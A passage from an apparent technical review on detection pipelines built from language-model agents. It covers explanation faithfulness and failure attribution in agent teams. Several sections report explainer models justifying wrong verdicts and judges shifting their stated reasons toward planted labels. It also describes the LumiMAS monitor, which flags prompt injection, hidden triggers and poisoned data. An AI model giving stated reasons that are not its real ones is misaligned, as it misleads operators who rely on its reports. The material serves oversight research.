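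The paper includes several measurements of individual stages, but none compares a stage's output with a known right answer:

| Stage | What Trinh and colleagues measured | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Number of sub-claims, and the share that someone could verify | Whether the sub-claims preserve the meaning |
| Queries | Final F1 with one to five queries per sub-claim | Whether more queries found the right evidence |
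| Evidence | Share of links from credible sources | Whether the evidence reached the last agent |
| Verdict | Final F1 | Whether errors began here or earlier |
| Explanation | Rankings by GPT-4 | Whether the explanation gives the real reasons |

The paper treats the high share of verifiable sub-claims as a sign of effective splitting, but a sub-claim can be verifiable and still be bad, as "Icardi is on loan from the Argentina national team" is. The system also discards sub-claims it classifies as unverifiable, up to 17% in one setting, and the paper does not test whether it discards the right ones.

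The problem with these omissions is clearest when the system fails. With a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, F1 fell to between 0.315 and 0.369. A system that gives every claim the same verdict scores 0.333 when half the claims are true, so the pipeline may have given nearly every claim the same verdict. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the design overwhelmed the small model, but their results can't show whether it failed at splitting, searching or judging. Stored evidence packets would have narrowed this down, as they did for Pavlíček and colleagues.

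### What should carry over to other detection tasks

The method of separating errors should transfer best, because it requires only a record of what the detector received and a list of what it should have received. A team working with logs could mark the lines that reveal each known fault and check whether their important details are still present after parsing. If the details are present and the detector's verdict is still wrong, a better parser is unlikely to help.

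Any detector that reports its verdict and its reasons in separate fields can give a verdict that contradicts those reasons, and ordinary code can find many of these contradictions. The choice of fallback matters more in fault detection than in fact-checking, because when the only verdicts are "normal" and "fault", a gate that falls back on "normal" would turn a detected contradiction into a missed fault.

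Splitting too finely is also a risk in pipelines with separate parsing, detection and explanation agents. Suppose a system flags a printer program whenever any of 18 settings looks wrong, and each sound setting has an independent 2% chance of looking wrong. It would flag about 30% of sound programs. A parser that breaks up a message can also lose the connections between its parts, for example by turning "backup failed because disk full" into two unrelated events.

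It also seems sensible to keep each extracted field with the raw text it came from. The evidence for this is more limited, since Akhter and colleagues showed a benefit on only one dataset and with human-selected passages, but it agrees with Bu and colleagues' results on re-grounding. The error percentages should not carry over to logs or printer programs, because they depend on the judge, the collection and the annotators' standard of proof, and because these inputs normally reach the pipeline without a search through millions of passages.

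## Tests of whether the explanation matches the decision

When a fact-checking judge's verdict contradicted its own evidence, ordinary code could find the mismatch because the same model had recorded both the verdict and its assessment of each passage. Mismatches are harder to find when a separate agent writes the explanation, because that agent did not make the decision and can only reconstruct the reasons from the handoff. If the handoff contains only some data and the word "fault", many reasons would fit, and the handoff doesn't show which ones the detector used.

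Passing the detector's reasons to the explanation agent helps, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning omitted changes to the input that had affected their answers. The detector may therefore record the wrong reasons, and the explanation agent may also misreport what the detector recorded.

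### One wrong verdict, three explanations

Take again the printer program that sets the nozzle to 240 degrees, above the recommended 200 to 220, while the parsing agent reports 210. This time the detection agent sees only the parsed settings and wrongly labels the program sound. Here are three invented explanations of that verdict:

| Explanation | Plausible | Correct about the program | Faithful to the decision |
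|---|---|---|---|
| "The bed is at 60 degrees, which prevents warping." (The program never heats the bed.) | Yes | No | No |
| "The nozzle is hot, at 240 degrees, but the fan runs at full speed." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The nozzle is at 210 degrees, inside the recommended range." | Yes | No | Yes |

An explanation is *plausible* if it would convince a reader, *correct* if its statements about the input are true, and *faithful* if it gives the detector's actual reasons. The faithful explanation here contains a false number, 210, but it is the most useful of the three for finding the parsing error, because anyone who compares that number with the program will discover it. A reader could not find the error from the second explanation. Only an agent that was given the original program could have written that explanation, so re-grounding the explainer can make its explanations more accurate but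 less faithful. An explainer given both numbers should report that they conflict.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can write rationales, which may be useful, but does not show that the model has identified the source of a decision.

### What each test can reveal

| Test | Procedure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
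|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the verdict | Give the explainer the same data with the opposite verdict | An explainer that will justify anything | Whether the original explanation was faithful |
| Remove the evidence | Return a cited item to a normal value and rerun the detector | Cited evidence that made no difference | Items that can each replace another |
| Check the citations | Compare each statement with the detector's input and rules | Invented or misread evidence | True statements about evidence that did not matter |
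| Plant a cause | Create a known fault and see whether the explanation names it | A wrong diagnosis | Whether the detector reacted to the fault or to something else |

Moccardi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *RAID*, use the removal test to analyze alarms about attacks on industrial equipment. If s(x) is the anomaly score for a set of readings x, the importance of reading j is

Δⱼ = s(x) − s(x with reading j at its normal value)

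Suppose two readings are abnormal and either alone produces a score of 0.8. Resetting only one to normal leaves the score at 0.8, so each reading appears irrelevant when tested alone, although resetting both might lower the score to 0.3. Moccardi and colleagues therefore also test readings in pairs.

### Explanations that follow a label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a version of the flip test on language models that judge summaries. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences, and explained its preference. The researchers changed only the labels naming each summary's source. The judge saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an impressive but uninformative badge, or swapped labels followed by the correct ones.

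Let X be the texts, C the labels, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. A judge passes if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording resembles a description of the label. In other words, the labels should affect neither the ranking nor, on average, the explanation. To study explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues selected cases where the judge gave the same ranking with swapped labels as with none. If the explanation still moved toward the false label, the label had changed the stated reasons without changing the decision.

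In tests on 1,000 summaries, judges substantially adapted their reasoning to labels and badges. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference markedly reduced this effect. The judge first writes notes that quote the text, the system locks the notes, and the judge then scores the summaries from the notes alone. A detection agent could similarly record its evidence before giving a verdict and pass on both.

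A judge that ignores the labels can pass this test with an unfaithful explanation, one whose reasons played no part in the decision. The test would also fail a judge whose explanation correctly stated that a badge had influenced it. These judges explained their own decisions. A separate explanation agent has less information about how the decision was made, so its explanations could be worse.

### Checking a report against the detector's rules

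RAID is a better test of faithfulness because its detector, an *isolation forest*, is not a language model. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to readings that only a few splits separate from the rest. Software can list every condition on the path to a decision, so the explanation can be checked against that list.

Eight language-model agents each describe one part of the analysis, such as which readings are furthest from normal or the order in which they changed. Another agent combines the descriptions into an incident report, and a judge agent compares the report's statements with the detector's rules. The judge checked 1,040 statements across 26 alarms and classified 87% as matching the rules, 9% as misinterpreting them and 4% as having no corresponding rule. Typical mistakes were unjustified rounding, faulty conversions to percentages,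 and claims about causes that the numbers did not support. Reports averaged about five flawed statements out of 40.

It is unclear whether the judge counted statements in the reports or conditions in the rules. Each alarm's rule has exactly 40 conditions, and a freely written report would be unlikely to contain exactly 40 statements every time. If the judge scored conditions, the 4% may understate how much unsupported material the reports contained. The judge is also a language model, and Moccardi and colleagues report no human check of its scores.

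Of the 26 alarms, 14 were false. A report on a false alarm could describe the detector's reasoning accurately and still mislead an operator who took that accuracy as confirmation of an attack. The researchers do not give separate results for real and false alarms.

The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score of 0.998 for a later part of the system, which answers operators' questions from stored incident reports. The score measures whether those answers agree with the retrieved reports, not whether an explanation matches the decision. An answer that repeated a report's misreading would therefore get a perfect score.

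The isolation forest, which has readable rules, had a lower F1 than a neural network called TranAD on both datasets. On the first, TranAD scored 0.462 and the isolation forest 0.409, but TranAD had twice the false-positive rate. On the second, the scores were 0.555 and 0.255, and TranAD also had fewer false positives. Moccardi and colleagues kept the isolation forest as the default because TranAD's score does not show which signals caused an alarm.

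### Explanations built from the detector's evidence

*LogSemFuse* describes a different way to connect the explanation to the decision. The system combines four yes-or-no signals from a conventional log detector, a set of short event patterns, a set of rules and a language model. Its explanation lists the patterns and rules that matched and adds the language model's rationale.

The listed patterns and rules did contribute signals to the decision, so this part of the explanation has a sound basis. The language model's rationale is less reliable because the decision uses only the model's risk label and confidence, not its written reasoning. Removing the model's signal changed F1 by about 0.02 or less in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset, so the rationale comes from a component that usually made little difference to overall performance. F1 does not show which individual verdicts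 depended on the model, however. The conventional detector contributes only a score or label, so if it alone raised the alarm, the explanation cannot include the reason.

The evaluation measured only the quality of the explanations. Fourteen people, nine of them PhD students, rated explanations of ten anomalous log sessions. They gave LogSemFuse's explanations 4.13 out of 5 overall and those written directly by GPT-4o-mini 3.06. Since all ten sessions were real anomalies, the study could not test how readers would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm. The raters may also have rewarded confidence. In the published example, the lower-rated method's explanation referred tentatively to "potential issues with block management", while LogSemFuse's gave a definite diagnosis of "a replication pipeline breakdown", although there is no reference to replication in the log lines shown.

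Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhishGuard*, describe a phishing detector whose explanations can omit the main reason for a verdict. Three agents examine an email's text, links and metadata, and each produces a probability of phishing and a list of reasons. A learned program gives each agent a weight, which varies from email to email, and the final score is

y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where p is an agent's probability and w its weight. A fourth agent then turns the three lists of reasons into a plain-language explanation. Its prompt does not mention the weights.

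Suppose the text, link and metadata agents give phishing probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The final score is 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.25, so the system would probably call the email legitimate. But two of the three agents have given reasons to suspect phishing, so an explanation that treated all three equally would mostly contain reasons against the verdict. Adding the weights and the final score to the handoff would be an easy improvement.

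Xue and colleagues tested only the quality of the explanations. They measured fluency, coherence and readability, and compared the wording with one cybersecurity expert's analyses of some of the phishing emails. The similarity score was 0.82 with the simplifying agent and 0.64 without it. The explanations therefore resembled what an expert would write, but they may not give the system's reasons for its decision. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets contain no correct explanations for comparison and that they did not study users.

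### Scoring explanations against a known failure

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors teams of language-model agents. Its detector is a neural network that learns what normal runs look like, including how long they take, how many tokens they use and what the agents write, and flags runs that differ too much. A classification agent then labels the flagged run as having a hallucination, bias, one of three kinds of attack, or no problem, and another agent looks for the source of the problem.

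These explanation agents read the log, but their prompts do not include the detector's scores or the features that looked abnormal, so they make a new diagnosis instead of explaining the original alarm. If the detector flagged a run because it took too long, the agent might cite a false statement in the text as the problem. That statement might be what caused the failure, in which case the explanation would be correct about the failure but unfaithful to the detector's decision.

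Solomon and colleagues scored the explanations out of 10, with up to four points for identifying the known failure, three for evidence and three for completeness. The average was 7.5 when this rubric was applied automatically. Three experts, who saw the log excerpt and the correct label, rated a subset of the explanations at 7.3 on average. Both methods tested correctness and quality, but not faithfulness.

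The automatic scores and the experts' scores had similar averages but ranked the types of failure differently. Explanations of malicious instructions in the user's prompt scored highest on the automatic rubric (8.1), and explanations of bias scored lowest (6.9). The experts reversed this order, giving bias 7.6 and malicious prompts 6.9. The rubric also seems lenient. The classification agent put most attacks delivered through outside content, such as a web page, in the wrong category, yet explanations of these attacks averaged 3.4 out of 4 for identifying the failure. That average may come from a different sample, but a high score does not guarantee the right diagnosis.

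### Does a second look catch wrong verdicts?

A separate explainer can make explanations easier to read. In Xue and colleagues' tests, adding the simplifying agent raised the score on a standard readability scale from 27 to 41. Higher scores mean easier text, though 41 is still usually considered difficult. A separate agent can also consult reference material. The agents in RAID look up what each sensor measures and its normal range, which helps them interpret abstract numbers as physical events. However, Moccardi and colleagues suspect that this background information also encouraged some of the unsupported claims about causes.

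The strongest potential advantage is that a separate agent might notice that the verdict is wrong. In LumiMAS, the classification agent can cancel an alarm by calling the run normal. Solomon and colleagues report that this lowered the false-positive rate by about 60% on average, with "only a slight decrease in recall". The table gives results for their combined detector, with 100 normal and 100 faulty runs in each test:

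| Problem in the faulty runs | False alarms, before → after | Faults detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 10 → 2 | 63 → 58 |
| Bias | 37 → 31 | 69 → 62 |
| False information in the prompt | 27 → 7 | 90 → 75 |
| Prompt that wastes resources | 27 → 4 | 100 → 83 |
| Hidden trigger in the prompt | 27 → 4 | 51 → 50 |
| Malicious web page | 3 → 0 | 97 → 85 |
| Poisoned database | 64 → 22 | 64 → 60 |
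| Total | 195 → 70 | 534 → 473 |

The agent cancelled 125 of 195 false alarms (64%) but also 61 of 534 real ones (11%). In the bias test it did more harm than good, cancelling six false alarms and seven real ones. It ran only after an alarm, so it could not recover faults the detector had missed.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If 100 out of 10,000 runs were faulty and the average rates held, the second look would reduce alarms from about 2,830 to 1,060 and faults found from 76 to 68. That could make an unmanageable system usable, but missing eight more faults would be more than a "slight" loss if they were attacks. The check also took about 7 to 13 seconds per alarm, compared with a fraction of a second for the detector.

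In a different setting, Raval and colleagues found almost no benefit from having a language model review another program's decisions as it explained them. The program, which was not a language model, tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. At each step, the language model received the program's previous estimate of demand, the new reading, the updated estimate, a forecast and the action taken, then wrote one sentence for an operator. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each explained 20 actions that the researchers classed as wrong, and each justified between 80% and 95% of them.

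The prompt encouraged this by asking why the program had chosen the action, which implied a good reason, and by telling the explainer to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The researchers describe the rates as upper bounds and did not try a neutral prompt. The explainers also lacked information they needed to recognize a wrong action. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the program's planner rated an opposite action more highly, but the explainers saw neither the actual change nor the ratings. (This definition is puzzling, because the program was supposed to choose the action with the best rating.) Some of the justifications may have been faithful. If the program raised output because it expected demand to rise, an explanation giving that reason is accurate even if the expectation was wrong.

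In another test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive demand readings. None of the 30 explanations included any doubt about the data. When actual demand was 52,180 megawatts but the reading was 52,780, GPT-4o described an increase in generation as a "routine response". That description matched the reading the program had, but it was false about the grid.

The result does not show that explainers generally cannot detect bad data. The false readings shifted the program's estimate by at most 490 megawatts, and the estimate was normally off by about 403. The explainer also received only one step at a time, and Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical detector would have caught the change.

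The LumiMAS agent probably did better partly because it had the full log and was allowed to answer "normal". The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor mattered. But an explainer that sees only the verdict and the data that led to it, and is told to justify the verdict, is unlikely to correct it. A builder who wants the verdict checked should ask for an independent judgment before asking for an explanation, and count how many correct verdicts that judgment overturns.

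## Finding the responsible agent from execution records

When a verdict is wrong, the execution trace is often the only evidence of which stage caused the error. Identifying that stage is called failure attribution. Most research on it concerns teams of agents that browse the web, write code or solve mathematics problems, and many of these teams choose which agent acts next during the run. The definitions and tests from this research also apply to a pipeline with separate parsing, detection and explanation agents, but the accuracy figures do not transfer directly because the pipeline has fewer agents and a fixed order.

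### The first mistake and the decisive one

Suppose again that a printer program sets the nozzle to 240 degrees, above the recommended 200 to 220, and the pipeline reports that the program is sound. The *first point of failure* is the earliest step that contains a mistake, whether or not that mistake made the run fail. The *decisive step* is the one that made the run fail, and the *responsible agent* is the one that acted at that step.

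Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one mistake corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, the run could still have recovered, so they treat that agent's failure to catch it as the decisive step. Three invented runs show how the answers can differ:

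| Parser reports | Detector receives | First mistake | Decisive for Zhang and colleagues | Decisive for Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozzle 240, but a slightly wrong fan speed | Settings only | Parser | Detector | Detector |
| Nozzle 210 | Settings only | Parser | Parser | Parser |
| Nozzle 210 | Settings and program, with an instruction to compare them | Parser | Parser | Detector |

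In the first run, correcting the fan speed would not change the verdict, so the parser's mistake did no harm, even though it came first. The two rules disagree only about the third run, where either a better parser or a better check by the detector would have prevented the failure. In all three runs, the operator first sees the problem in the explainer's report, although the explainer correctly described the verdict it received.

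### What a useful trace contains

Chen and colleagues store each step's inputs, outputs and tool calls, along with the agents' instructions, the system's design and code, and an environment in which a developer can repeat the run. Software between stages can shorten or reformat a message, but builders may neglect to record inputs because they look like copies of earlier outputs. If a trace holds only outputs, a reader cannot tell whether a detector ignored the word "interrupt" or never received it.

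Chen and colleagues measured the value of this information on 220 failed runs from two teams of agents and one programming agent. A language-model agent searched each trace, with the right answer to the task available, and named the responsible agent and the decisive step:

| Contents of the trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No instructions, configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
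| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A pipeline in daily use does not have the correct answer. Without it, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the responsible step.

Even with the complete trace, the method therefore got the step wrong in most cases. One reason is that an early mistake may have no visible effect until much later. In Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by an orchestrator, the method found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that runs with errors often finish without any error signal. A more basic limitation is that a trace records only what happened, not what the verdict would have been after a correct parse.

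### Correcting one step and running the rest again

A developer can answer that question directly with a *counterfactual test*. They restore the pipeline to its state just before the suspect step, replace the step's output with a correct one, rerun the later stages and check whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues' definition describes this test, but their annotators applied it by reading logs and judging what would have happened.

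In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran the systems from the step suspected of causing the failure. A language model chose that step and edited the plan or an instruction there before the run continued. This turned 18% to 28% of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes. For another system, working on arithmetic problems, the figure was 49%.

A success after an edit proves little by itself, because reruns vary. The researchers behind *MASIF* therefore compared each corrected run with an unchanged rerun from the same point. They used 50 failed and 50 successful runs for each combination of system and task. The table shows the percentage that succeeded the second time:

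| System and task | Failed runs, unchanged | Failed runs, corrected | Successful runs, unchanged | Successful runs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0 | 47.2 | 98.0 | 91.7 |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0 | 42.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0 | 35.8 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0 | 51.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| MathChat, arithmetic | 42.1 | 49.4 | 89.3 | 90.5 |
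| Magentic-One, general tasks | 2.7 | 7.6 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5 | 5.8 | 40.2 | 39.2 |

The effect of a correction is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. In the last three rows, the difference for failed runs is too small to distinguish from chance. On arithmetic, rerunning the system unchanged turned 42.1% of failures into successes. Ma and colleagues' 49% comes from the same set of problems and a related system, so reruns alone might account for much of it. Magentic-One's results vary so much that only 36.7% of its successful runs succeeded again when rerun unchanged.

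The large effects on exam questions also need careful interpretation. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections, and on a multiple-choice exam a correction can come close to supplying the answer. The correction might then rescue the run because Gemini got the answer right, even if the original step had not caused the failure.

Correcting one step at a time can also fail to identify any responsible agent. Suppose the parser wrongly reports 210 degrees and the detector uses a wrong range of 200 to 250. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the verdict at "sound", so neither appears decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the later agents act correctly once the parser is corrected. This makes the parser responsible, but it describes a run that the real pipeline would not produce. Ma and colleagues found that, in other failures, several different edits could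 each repair the same task, as in the third printer run.

### MAST and Who&When

Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They derived the types from more than 150 runs, and the collection has since grown to about 1,600, labelled with help from language models. Three people who independently labelled 15 runs had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high, but the sample is small, and the labels show the type of failure but not where it occurred.

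Inadequate checking is the heading most relevant to a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of forecasting agents in which the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, does give locations. It names the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures from 127 systems. One of the systems is Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the others. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. The table gives accuracy on the agent and then the step, in percent, for methods that did not have the right answer to the task:

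| Method | Algorithm-assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0 / 15.3 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Opus 5, one step at a time | 54.4 / 42.4 | 58.6 / 25.9 |
| Opus 5, influence graphs | 71.2 / 55.2 | 63.8 / 29.3 |

The GPT-4o results are from 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Given the whole log, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent about half the time but did worse than random guessing at identifying the step. The paper's headline accuracies, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from two different methods.

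*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the Opus 5 results and set the record in August 2026 for finding the decisive step in algorithm-assembled teams. Newer models account for much of the improvement, since reading one step at a time found 42.4% of the decisive steps with Opus 5 and 15.3% with GPT-4o. The choice of model mattered less with influence graphs, which found 53.2% with DeepSeek V3.2. On Magentic-One's longer runs, the best methods still found fewer than a third of the decisive steps.

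In *DeFA* (2026), models that read the record one step at a time found the exact step at fault in 22% to 27% of Who&When failures, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is not hard for the algorithm-assembled teams, which took at most ten steps.

### When experts disagree about the cause

These scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label doubtful in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. The samples are small, but they indicate that a low score does not always mean the model was wrong.

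In a larger study, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, while 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The researchers conclude that language models had seemed poor at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

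This conclusion goes too far, because the study changed the models and the scoring as well as the labels. Experts who can mark any number of steps will also mark minor mistakes, and they may disagree about those while agreeing on the main cause. Chen and colleagues asked for a single agent and a single step, and measured agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect. Experts agree fairly well, but not well enough to assume that one person's label is correct.

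A method can also score well without analysing the failure if the steps labelled as responsible tend to occur at the same position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much a method improves on a guess based only on position. In a pipeline where parsing caused 70% of failures, a program that always blamed the parser would be right 70% of the time.

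### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by causing the failures themselves. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with runs that had succeeded with the models' randomness set to zero. A language model then planted errors in chosen agents by altering what an agent received or produced. The researchers kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 9,533 failures across six systems and six kinds of task.

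Each run had succeeded without the planted errors, so they almost certainly caused its failure. If a run contained two planted errors, its label lists both, even though one might have been enough to make it fail. Discarding the runs that still succeeded also removed errors that were harmless or that later agents repaired. The dataset is therefore useful for training and testing attribution methods, but not for estimating how often an error makes a run fail.

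*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which applies the same approach to 12,326 failures and also labels the decisive step. Some of its planted errors may be unusually easy to find. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is already nearly perfect, and *BLADE* (2026) had to delete leftover data that revealed where the errors were.

Automatically labelled failures also make it practical to train specialized models. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained one that considers agents and steps together. It first represents each step in the context of the steps around it, then builds a representation of each agent from that agent's steps and uses it to reassess each step. This makes sense because the same action can be right for one agent and a mistake for another. For instance, a parser is supposed to produce the parsed data, but a detector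 that rewrites them is exceeding its role.

On a dataset with automatically generated labels, ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The strongest earlier method scored 75.2% and 52.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training, scored 54.3% and 32.7%. These figures are not comparable with the Who&When scores, because here ASCon was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. ASCon makes its final predictions for agents and steps separately, so it got both right in somewhere between 44% and 63% of cases.

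### Several errors in one run

Naming one decisive step can leave most of a run's errors unexplained. TRAIL, a collection of 148 runs, contains 841 labelled errors, or nearly six per run. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, try to work out which types of error lead to which others. They look for pairs in which type A usually comes before type B, and in which B is more common in runs that contain A:

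P(B | A) − P(B | no A) > 0

A difficult task could make both errors more likely, so this pattern does not prove that A causes B. For the most promising pairs, Hou and colleagues correct A, regenerate the reasoning that follows and check whether B disappears. They keep all tool results unchanged, so they would miss an effect that works through a tool, such as a bad search query that returns the wrong page.

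Once a language model has found one error, it uses the resulting graph to decide which others to look for. With gpt-oss-120B, this raised F1 for identifying the types of error in TRAIL's general-assistant runs from 25.8% to 37.2%. The score for getting both type and location right rose only from 4.6% to 9.5%, and it stayed at zero on programming runs. The graph helps a model notice that further errors are likely, but it helps much less in locating them. Hou and colleagues also built the graph from all the annotated runs, apparently including those they tested on, so the gains might be smaller on new data.

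*MASIF* covers errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, which attribution methods usually ignore. In a collection of 1,828 runs, these errors appeared in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones.

An orchestrator dealt with 9.8% of these errors by redirecting the work, and 17.6% passed into later steps without repair. The unrepaired share was higher in successful runs (51 of 225 errors) than in failed ones (485 of 2,819), so an error that spreads does not always ruin the result. However, correcting the errors turned 47.2% of MetaGPT's failed runs into successes, compared with 1.0% for unchanged reruns, which suggests that many of those errors would count as decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

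The percentages are specific to the systems the researchers chose. In the original collection, ChatDev made one such error in 42 runs on exam questions. In the later experiment, which appears to have used a different model, it made 176 errors in 100 runs.

Error counts also depend on the annotator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two people reviewed 73 of its labels and both accepted 64, but they found another 21 errors that Gemini had missed. In a separate comparison with three other models, fewer than two of the others supported about 31% of Gemini's labels. A count of errors in traces therefore partly reflects how the annotator divides up a run and what it labels as a mistake.

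### Checks for each agent

A fixed pipeline allows a more direct approach because people can write down each agent's job. In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), people define each agent's role, expected input and output, and criteria for acceptable work. A separate *verifier* for each agent, trained on human judgments, then predicts whether a person would accept the agent's output. It uses a language model's scores on the criteria, measures of the agent's confidence, and the agent's position in the plan.

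In one example, ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats three. A subtraction agent reports that five are left instead of 13, the next agent returns a blank, and the last one cannot calculate the owner's earnings. All three outputs are wrong, but an inspector who checks them in the plan's order finds the subtraction error first.

Whoever writes the criteria must choose between testing whether an agent's output is true and testing whether it follows from the agent's input. If the parser misreports a reading as 210 degrees, a detector that calls this "in range" has done its job correctly but given the wrong verdict. The first test would fail both agents, while the second would fail only the parser. The second is better for attribution, but the first is still necessary for deciding whether the result is safe to use.

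Sung and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, whose steps a person can easily judge. They also removed cases where the planning agent had divided the task badly, so the study does not cover failures that begin with the plan.

### What changes in a fixed pipeline

Attribution should be considerably easier in a pipeline that runs each of its three stages once. Identifying the stage also identifies the step, so the large gap between agent-level and step-level accuracy disappears. Nine of the 14 doubtful Who&When labels involved systems that had attempted a task several times, with separate mistakes in each attempt. This does not happen in a pipeline without retries. The other five involved unclear responsibility between an orchestrator and a helper. That problem remains only where two stages share a duty, as when a re-grounded detector is supposed to check the parser.

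*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several MAST failure types, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context.

The counterfactual test also takes little work with so few stages. Suppose a pipeline has missed a fault, and a person who compares the parse with the raw input finds a mistake in the parse. The person corrects it and runs the detector 20 times on each version. If the verdict is right 17 times with the correction and twice without it, the parsing error very probably caused the failure. If the counts are three and two, the error probably made little difference, and the detector needs to be examined. Barrak's algorithm could not distinguish these cases, because it attributed the failure to the first agent whenever all three were wrong. Like REPA's method for locating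 a faulty agent, the test needs a correct version for comparison, but only of one parse.

Over many cases, such tests would show which stage causes the most failures. Even weak methods can be informative when their results are combined. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three GPT-4o methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault in Magentic-One. But a failure can be traced only if someone knows that the result was wrong. If operators investigate every alarm and never check inputs labelled "normal", the records will contain many false alarms and few missed faults. The stage blamed most often will then be the one that causes false alarms, even if another stage causes more serious faults to be missed.

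## Human inspection, record-keeping and responsibility

Builders hope that visible intermediate outputs will help people notice a wrong result in time to act on it. Two small user studies provide some evidence of how people use these outputs.

### Do people find the errors?

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested AGDebugger, a tool that displays the messages between agents and lets a developer rewind a run, edit a message and continue from there. The 14 participants, all experienced with language models, worked on two questions that the multi-agent system Magentic-One had answered wrongly, one about baseball statistics and one about the birthplaces of US presidents. Magentic-One's agents plan, browse and write code rather than parse, detect and explain, but participants also had to find a mistake in a chain of messages.

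In the first part, six participants read the records of both failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that could not rewind. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about ten minutes reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, and two of the eight succeeded.

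All the participants knew from the start that the run had failed and what the right answer was. The study therefore measured diagnosis, which is easier than noticing a fault behind a fluent report that everything is normal. The low success rate is also an imperfect measure of how many participants understood the errors. Some of the six who failed may have understood them, since they wrote sensible instructions that the web-browsing agent could not carry out. One of the two who succeeded told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, which avoided the problem without necessarily finding its cause.

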